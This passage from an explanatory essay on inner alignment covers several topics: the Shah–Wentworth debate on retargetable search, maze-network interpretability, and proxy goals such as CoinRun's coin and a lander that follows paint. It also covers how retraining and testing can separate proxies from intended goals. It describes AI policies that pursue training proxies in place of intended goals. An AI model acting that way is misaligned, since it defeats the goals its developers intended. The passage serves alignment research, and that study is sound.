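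Wentworth answered that good rules of thumb depend mostly on the environment, so a search could keep them if its goal changed. Another commenter pointed to the chess engine Stockfish, whose fast judgements about positions all concern winning. If Stockfish's goal were instead about the number of pawns, those judgements and its endgame tables would be useless.

Shah and Wentworth eventually found that they had pictured different systems. Shah had imagined a network that is one large search for one objective. Wentworth meant a network that repeatedly calls a search to solve smaller problems, as a person does when planning a day, and he wanted to replace only the goal of the outermost call. Shah accepted that this design was plausible and saw no strong reason why retargeting it would fail. He still expected real systems to rely more on skills tuned to their training, with search in a minor role.

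Wentworth suggested that a system without retargetable search may not be so dangerous. A search-free controller as effective as a planner would be a counterexample, and retargeting would offer no way to correct it. Shah preferred methods that can use weaker evidence about a network. In debate, for instance, two AI systems argue before a human judge, and one could point out that the other's internal activity concerns making pathogens. This could help whether or not either system searches.

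Another measure aimed at search is to limit a network's internal computation. Demski objected that a controller that uses a formula would still work under such a limit. A limit of 1,000 predictions would prevent the search for an interception course, but it wouldn't affect the pursuer that solves one equation. Demski also noted that nobody knows of a limit that reliably eliminates mesa-searchers.

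### Looking for one objective

Barnett warned that tools looking for a single objective would fail on his switch-case agent, and Hubinger replied that a fixed switch is easy to interpret. The maze network partly supports both views. A tool that looked only for a cheese objective would have found the 11 channels and missed the attraction to the corner. But three distances were enough to predict most of the network's choices between the cheese and the corner, even though nobody had written the rule down. The distances still left nearly a fifth of the outcomes unexplained, in a network with 3.5 million parameters and a very simple task.

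The behaviour might fit a single objective. Turner's team considered an agent that gets a small reward every turn for being near the corner and a fixed reward for standing on the cheese, and that doesn't know the cheese ends the episode. Such an agent could head sometimes for the corner and sometimes for the cheese without a separate mechanism for switching between them. The team was somewhat sceptical that this would match the data in detail. Turner also thought that the network does not internally represent and optimise a reward function, and he offered to bet on it. Someone trying to correct the mouse would lower the value of the corner everywhere if it has a single objective, but would change the conditions under which the corner takes over if it has a switching mechanism.

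### Separating the proxies in training

Developers can retrain a policy without knowing whether it searches. If the proxy and the intended goal sometimes favour different actions in training, a policy that follows the proxy earns less reward. Randomly placing the coin in 2 per cent of training levels was enough to greatly change the CoinRun agent's behaviour.

The lander with two weights shows why a small share of such cases can work but may work slowly. Its paint signal was three times as strong as its flag signal, and training stopped with weights of a = 0.1 for the flags and b = 0.3 for the paint. Suppose that in some training landings the paint is in a place unrelated to the flags. However small that share is, only a = 1 and b = 0 gives zero error, so gradient descent will eventually reach those weights, but it first moves quickly to weights near the old shortcut and then corrects them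 much more slowly.

| Share of landings with paint and flags unrelated | How much slower the correction is than the first phase |
|---|---|
| 2% | About 280 times |
| 50% | About 13 times |
| 100% | 9 times |

If training ends after the first phase, the lander will still follow paint, even though the data contained everything needed to teach it otherwise.

Varying the goal's position more widely during training doesn't always remove a proxy. Langosco and colleagues trained 15 networks to reach cheese in a maze, placing the cheese in a top-right region whose size ranged from one square to 15 by 15 squares, depending on the network. Mini and colleagues found that the two networks trained with the smallest regions did not pursue cheese outside the top-right 5 by 5 squares. The other 13 did, but all were less likely to reach cheese farther from the corner. The analysis used only about 550 mazes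 per network and doesn't show how often each network failed, so we can't tell from it how much the wider regions helped.

Designers can separate only the proxies they have thought of. Testing with separated proxies has the same limit, but it takes less effort, because designers can learn more from a few hundred mazes with decision squares than from thousands in which both goals lead the same way. If a policy passes 300 randomly chosen tests, its failure rate in situations of that kind is probably below 1 per cent, because a policy that failed 1 per cent of the time would pass all 300 only about one time in 20. This estimate doesn't apply to other kinds of situation, such as the faulty sensor that Boeing left out of its simulator tests.
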